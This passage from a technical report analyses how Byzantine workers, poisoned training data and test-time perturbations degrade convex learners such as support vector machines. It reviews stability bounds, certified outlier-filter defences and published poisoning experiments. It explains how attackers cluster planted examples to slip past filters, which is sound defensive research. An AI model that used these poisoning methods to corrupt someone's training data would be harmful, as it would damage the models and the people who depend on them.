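2sρ²T(√κ + 1/((n − f)M)).

For f ≥ n/3 they prove a corresponding lower bound. Their example has n = 9 workers, f = 3 of them Byzantine, and the loss zw, with a single weight w and z between −ρ and ρ. Three honest workers hold only examples with z = ρ, and the other three hold only examples with z = −ρ. The Byzantine workers all send 2ρ. The six gradients with the smallest variance as a group are then the three Byzantine ones and the three equal to ρ. Their average is 1.5ρ, so with step size s the server moves the weight by 1.5sρ in every round, even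 though the honest gradients average to zero.

If one honest example changes from ρ to 0, the Byzantine workers detect the slightly different gradient and start to send enormous values, which the server discards. The server then uses the honest average, which is nearly zero. Changing one example therefore keeps the model almost still when it would otherwise have moved 1.5sρT, however many examples each worker holds. Poisoned workers cannot do this, because they cannot react during training.

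The proved separation is narrower than the paper's subtitle, *Byzantine Failures Hurt Generalization More than Data Poisoning*, suggests. When f is between n/3 and a fixed fraction below n/2, the Byzantine rate is √(f/(n − f)) and the poisoning rate is f/(n − f). The Byzantine rate is then at most √2 times the poisoning rate, and the unspecified constants could hide that difference. The gap becomes large only as f approaches n/2. With 50 bad workers out of 101, √(f/(n − 2f)) is 7.1 and f/(n − f) is 0.98. For f below n/3, there is no strong lower bound for Byzantine workers. When 10% of workers are bad, the upper bound has order 0.33 and the poisoning rate is 0.11, but nobody has proved that the difference is real.

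A penalty helps here, as it does against test-time attacks. If the loss is strongly convex with constant μ, 1/μ replaces sT in the upper bound, so the bound on the damage no longer grows with the number of steps.

### When the combining rule itself separates the runs

If the server averaged all the gradients, poisoned data would add nothing to the stability bound, because the poisoned examples would be a fixed part of the objective and every step on it would be non-expansive. The model would be stable but might be fitted to the wrong objective. Robust aggregation rules reduce that error but are somewhat less stable.

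The reason is that a weighted average of gradients, with weights fixed in advance, is the gradient of the same weighted average of the losses. A rule that is not affine, such as a median, need not return the gradient of any function. For a single weight this does no harm, because a median of non-decreasing slopes is also non-decreasing. With two weights it can already go wrong. Let three workers have the losses

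- ½(w₁ + 2w₂)² + 10w₂,
- ½(2w₁ + w₂)² + 10w₁,
- −10w₁ − 10w₂.

All three are convex and smooth, with β = 5. Near the origin, the coordinate-wise median selects the first worker's value for w₁ and the second worker's for w₂, so the combined "gradient" is (w₁ + 2w₂, 2w₁ + w₂). A run that starts at the origin stays there. If another run starts nearby in the direction (1, −1), the combined gradient points back towards the origin, so each step against it moves the run further away. With s = 1/β = 0.2, the distance between the runs grows by 20% at every step, and runs that start 0.001 apart are about 1.5 apart after 40 steps. Averaging the same three gradients would shrink the distance by about 7% at each step.

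The growth in this example can occur even when every worker sends the true gradient of a convex loss. It is exponential while the runs stay near the origin. In contrast, the rule studied by Boudou and colleagues, which averages a selected group, causes at most a bounded jump per step. Two robust rules with similar accuracy on a single set of gradients can therefore differ greatly in stability over a whole training run.

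### Corrupted gradients in a single pass

A learner that uses each example once does not need stability at all. Online convex optimisation gives a direct guarantee through regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed w in hindsight. Suppose the learner starts at zero, shortens any gradient longer than ρ to length ρ, and projects each w onto the ball ‖w‖ ≤ B. An adversary replaces k of the T gradients. With s = B/(ρ√T), the standard analysis bounds the sum of g̃·(w − w*) over the rounds by ρB√T, where g̃ is the gradient that the learner used. In each corrupted round g̃ differs from the true gradient by at most 2ρ, and w is at most 2B from w*. The regret on the true losses is therefore at most

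ρB√T + 4ρBk.

If the true examples are independent draws from D and the adversary corrupts a fraction η of m rounds, the average of the iterates has expected excess risk at most

ρB/√m + 4ρBη.

This bound holds for every convex-Lipschitz problem in any dimension. With ρ = 1, B = 10, m = 80,000 and η = 1%, it is 0.44, compared with 2.00 for the stability bound on RLM. The added error from corruption is linear in η, whereas for RLM it can be of order √η on general convex problems.

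The improvement requires the adversary to act in each round without having seen later examples, because the proof relies on each fresh example being independent of the current w. If the adversary can inspect the whole sample first, it can repeat the earlier attack on the missing-coordinates problem by placing its planted examples at the start of the pass. Each one moves the weight on the invisible coordinate by 1/√m, and no clean example moves it back. With η = 1% and m = 80,000, the adversary needs 283 of its 800 planted examples to push the weight to 1, and the excess risk is then close to ½.

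## Experiments with poisoned and perturbed data

Most of the worst-case bounds in the earlier sections are far above the damage that any particular attack does to real data. Experiments measure that damage directly, which gives a lower bound on the worst case. If an attacker raises a classifier's error from 3% to 24%, the best possible attack with the same resources raises it to at least 24%. A failed attack does not show that the classifier is safe, because a better attack may exist.

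In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) report results for three attacks on one pair of handwritten digits. Each attack faced the same kind of outlier filter and planted examples equal in number to 30% of the clean training set. The attacks raised the test error by 1.1, 7.5 and 39 percentage points. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed the two weaker attacks, and they suspect that poor tuning may explain the gap between these and the strongest.

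### Evasion experiments

Test-time experiments on linear classifiers avoid this problem because the worst perturbation has a closed form, which gives the exact robust error on a test set. Bao and colleagues, for example, did not need to search for a better attack in their MNIST experiments.

The attacker has to search for inputs that evade a kernel classifier, and the measured error is again only a lower bound on the worst-case error. According to *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a simple search algorithm was enough to evade support vector machines and other kernel methods.

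Spammers watch the filter and adapt to it, so a fixed radius models them crudely. Around 2010, researchers modelled spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds, with a convex loss for each player. At equilibrium, neither the filter nor the spammer gains by changing its choice alone. In experiments on synthetic and real data, classifiers with the equilibrium weights were more robust to later manipulation. However, a spammer whose aims differ from those in the model may still do more damage.

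### One planted image in a hundred

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, showed that a single planted example can substantially raise a classifier's error. They trained linear support vector machines on 100 MNIST images to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. The attacker, who knew the training data and the learning algorithm, copied an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and then changed the pixels step by step to increase the hinge loss on held-out images. In example runs, adding this one image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. A randomly chosen image with a flipped label raised it much less.

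The penalty was fixed at C = 1, where C is the weight on the total hinge loss, so λ = 1/(2Cm) = 0.005 in the notation used here. By the stability argument, the extra image can then change the hinge loss on any example by at most ρ². Images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1 have norm at most 28, so the bound is 784. Since w = 0 has a hinge loss of only 1, this bound gives no useful protection at this sample size.

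Larger training sets are much harder to poison. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked the 1-versus-7 problem with 3% planted examples and no defence, which raised the error of a linear support vector machine by only 2.4 percentage points. They consider heavily subsampled versions of this problem an inadequate test. With 784 features and 100 images, a linear classifier has a lot of freedom to fit a single odd example, which an attacker can exploit.

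### A certificate for outlier removal

In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang looked for an upper bound on the damage any attack could do. The attacker adds εm poisoned examples to m clean ones, so at ε = 30%, 23% of the training set is poisoned. The defender first removes outliers and then minimises the hinge loss over weight vectors of bounded norm.

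The outlier filter has two parts. A "sphere" removes examples too far from the centroid of their labelled class, and a "slab" removes examples too far from it along the line joining the two centroids. Let F be the set of labelled examples that pass both tests. The bound follows in three steps:

1. With enough data and a limit on the norm, the expected loss is close to the average loss on the clean training examples.
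2. Losses are never negative, so the clean average is at most the clean average plus ε times the average loss on the planted examples.
3. The fitted w minimises this sum, so the sum is no larger at w than at any other allowed weight vector v.

The worst that planted examples can do to v is to sit where its loss is largest. Every v therefore gives an approximate upper bound on the damage,

U(v) = (average clean loss of v) + ε · (largest loss of v on F).

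U is convex, and the defender can minimise it over v by alternately finding the worst point in F for the current v and taking a gradient step that includes this point. The points found also form an attack, and the gap between the loss it causes and the upper bound shrinks as the search continues. For a given data set, the defender therefore learns an upper bound on the loss an attack could cause, along with the loss that a specific attack does cause.

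Besides the approximation in step 1, the certificate assumes that filtering out some clean examples barely changes the fit. This assumption becomes less plausible as the filter gets stricter, and Steinhardt and colleagues illustrate their filter with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data.

They began with an idealised filter that knows the true centroids. On the 1-versus-7 digits and on Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish, described by 2,048 features from a neural network), no attack they tried raised the error above 4%, even at ε = 30%. The certified bounds were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. Since U includes ε times the largest loss on F, a bound of 0.07 at ε = 0.3 means that some classifier has hinge loss of at most 0.23 on every point that passes the filter. That classifier gives every such point its stated label with a margin of at least 0.77, so the attacker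 cannot get an example that contradicts a good classifier past the filter.

The IMDB data, 25,000 reviews labelled as positive or negative, were much easier to attack. An attack with ε = 3% raised the error from 12% to 23%, despite the same kind of idealised filter. Each review is represented by its counts of 89,527 words, most of which are irrelevant to sentiment. Each irrelevant word adds a direction in which the attacker can move planted reviews without leaving F, but does not move the class centroids apart. The upper bound was also less informative for text, because it allowed fractional word counts and remained well above the damage from actual attacks.

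A real defender has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned data. Up to ε = 5%, the digits remained safe, with a worst-case training loss of 0.12. At ε = 30%, planted examples shifted the estimated centroids and rotated the slab, which let the attacker place points far outside the original limits. The error rose from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish. The 7% certificate for the digits remained valid only for a filter that uses the centroids of the clean data, which a real defender doesn't have.

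### Planted examples that look normal

Koh and colleagues tested five filters that a defender can build. They remove, respectively, examples that are far from their class centroid, far from that centroid along the line between the centroids, poorly fitted by an initial model, far from the main directions of variation, and far from their nearest neighbours. Each filter discards 5% of each class, and the attacker has to succeed against all five.

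The attacks work because these filters check examples one at a time. Planted examples placed close together are each other's nearest neighbours. The first model is also more likely to fit a cluster than a single stray point, so the planted examples' losses look normal. To pass the centroid filters, the attacker only has to keep the planted examples within the filters' limits, which a small number of such examples barely changes.

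Clustering the planted points barely weakens the attack. Koh and colleagues prove that if the filter accepts a fixed convex set of inputs for each class, any damage possible against a support vector machine or logistic regression is also possible with only two distinct planted points, one per class.

The table gives results for linear support vector machines with ε = 3%. The values of λ were selected by validation and are converted to this report's notation.

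| Data set | Training examples | Features | λ | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.005 | 0.7% | Little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.55 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 0.045 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 0.005 | 11.9% | 29% |

An older gradient-based attack against the same filters never raised the error on Enron above 10%. A defender who tested only against that attack would have underestimated the possible damage by more than half.

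The comparison with the earlier IMDB result is less direct. The error was 23% in 2017 and 29% here, but both the attacks and the filters changed, and the later filters had to estimate everything from poisoned data.

Filtering may still work despite these results. SEVER, described earlier, is designed to counter this sort of coordination. Its worst error on the Enron data with 3% outliers was lower than 24%, but it was tested against different attacks, so the comparison does not show which defence is better.

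### Which data sets resist

Suya and colleagues removed the defences to see which data sets are hard to poison even without them. They ran four leading attacks on each data set with ε = 3% and recorded the largest increase in error. The four attacks usually produced similar increases.

To explain the differences, they projected the data onto the weight vector learned from clean data and measured the separation between the two class means, the standard deviation within the classes, and the width of the region where the attacker may place points. Increases in error are in percentage points, and the last two columns are for support vector machines.

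| Data set | Clean error, SVM | Increase, SVM | Increase, logistic regression | Separation / standard deviation | Separation / width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 1.8 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 2.3 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 2.5 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 5.8 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 6.8 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron spam | 2.9% | 31.9 | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
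| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 33.0 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

Clean error is a poor predictor of vulnerability to poisoning. The Adult dataset has the highest clean error but was hard to poison. Suya and colleagues created Filtered Enron by deleting the 3% of messages nearest the decision boundary, which almost eliminated the clean error but left the data as vulnerable as before.

The ratio of separation to width tracks the damage more closely than the ratio of separation to standard deviation, which wrongly ranks Dogfish as safer than MNIST 4–9. The evidence is limited, since there are only seven data sets and two are nearly the same. Suya and colleagues claim only a correlation. For Adult, they also had to compute the ratios on correctly classified points, because ratios computed on all the test data predicted the final error but not the increase in error.

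The theory of Suya and colleagues gives a reason for the pattern. In a one-feature example, the two classes are equally common and Gaussian, with means −2 and 2 and standard deviation 1, and the attacker can place points anywhere between −u and u. Suya and colleagues fix the weight at 1 or −1, let the learner choose the threshold, and prove that the best attack uses only the two extreme inputs, −u and u, each with the wrong label.

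Their formula implies that, for ε = 3%, the attacker can shift the threshold by only 0.12 if u is below about 96. This raises the error from 2.28% to 2.36%. If u is above that, the planted points add so much to the correct classifier's hinge loss that the learner selects the reversed one, and the error jumps to 97.7%.

If the learner can also choose the size of the weight, the reversal has a simpler condition. Suppose that the attacker uses both extremes equally often. At w = 0, the clean data pull the weight upwards with a force equal to half the separation, here 2, and the planted points pull it downwards with force εu. The minimiser is negative if the downward force is larger, which happens when u exceeds 67. Since the allowed region has width 2u, the weight reverses exactly when

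separation / width < ε.

At ε = 0.03, Enron and Filtered Enron satisfy this condition and the other five data sets do not. This agrees with the experiments, although the Enron error rose only to 34.8%, far from a complete reversal. With more than 5,000 features, the attacker and the learner have many options besides flipping a single weight.

The sphere and slab filters provide a further test because they reduce the width available to the attacker. On Enron, they increased the ratio of separation to width from 0.01 to 0.11, close to the 0.14 of MNIST 4–9, but the attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%. The filters left the ratio of separation to standard deviation at 1.18, so the Enron classes still overlapped heavily, and shrinking the allowed region did not compensate for that overlap.

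Suya and colleagues also prove that, for general distributions, the error under any attack is at most the expected hinge loss of the classifier learned from clean data, plus ε times the hinge loss of a point a full width on the wrong side. This bound is the U(v) of Steinhardt and colleagues, with v set to that classifier and a cruder estimate of the largest loss. If the class means have margins of 1 and −1, the second term is 0.28 for MNIST 6–9, about ten times the measured increase. For Enron it is 6, so the bound is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

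### Whether a larger penalty helps

In the clean-data theory, corrupted examples can move the RLM solution by at most ρη/λ, so a larger λ gives a tighter bound. Koh and colleagues warn that increasing λ as a defence can backfire, because a strongly regularised learner is less able to fit the planted examples and may fit the clean ones less well instead.

A small example shows how this happens. Let the clean inputs be (0.05, 0) with label + and (−0.05, 0) with label −, and let 10% of the training set consist of copies of (−0.6, 0.8) with label +. The learner minimises the average hinge loss plus λ‖w‖², without a threshold. On clean data alone, it classifies everything correctly for every λ. On the poisoned data, solving for w gives:

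| λ | First weight | Error on clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0.12 | 0% |
| 0.03 | −0.12 | 100% |

When λ is small, the learner can put a large weight on the second feature. Only the planted examples have this feature, so the learner can fit them without changing any clean prediction. Above λ = 0.024, the penalty rules out a weight that large. The planted examples then pull the first weight down with a force of 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, and the clean examples pull it up with only 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045.

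This is consistent with the stability bound. When λ is large, the RLM solution is the average of yx divided by 2λ. Doubling λ then halves both the effect of the planted examples on w and the clean part of w, so the direction of w, which determines the predictions, stays the same.

Regularisation affects other attacks differently. In the missing-coordinates problem, doubling λ can halve the damage, because the attacker exploits a feature that the clean training data do not determine, and a penalty limits the weights on such features. In the one-feature problem of the previous subsection, λ does not affect whether the weight reverses sign, because the penalty λw² has zero slope at w = 0.

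Whether more regularisation helps therefore depends on what the attacker exploits. The error figures above do not show how often it helps on real data, because Biggio and colleagues kept C at 1 throughout, and the data sets in the table from Koh and colleagues differ in other ways besides λ. Dogfish had by far the largest λ and was still easier to poison than MNIST 1–7, but it also had far fewer examples per feature.

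The effect of raising λ on clean accuracy is easier to predict. Koh and colleagues selected λ by validation on clean data, so none of the other values they tried had a lower validation error. Raising λ as a defence would therefore reduce clean accuracy or, at best, leave it unchanged. If a defender tunes λ on the poisoned data, the planted examples also influence the choice of λ.

### From benchmarks to deployed systems

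All the error rates in this section come from benchmark or synthetic data, and the attackers usually had broad access. In the experiments of Koh and colleagues, the attacker knew the clean training set, the test set and the exact value of λ. They justify this by the principle that a defence should not rely on secrecy. An ordinary spammer, who can only send messages and guess at the filter's settings, may do less damage than these experiments measured.

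Steinhardt and colleagues cite several demonstrated vulnerabilities in deployed systems, but they give no figures for how much the error of a deployed convex learner rose. Their certificate cannot supply these figures, because computing it requires the clean training data, which the operator of a poisoned system does not have. They recommend using it to compare defences at the design stage, on data sets known to be clean.
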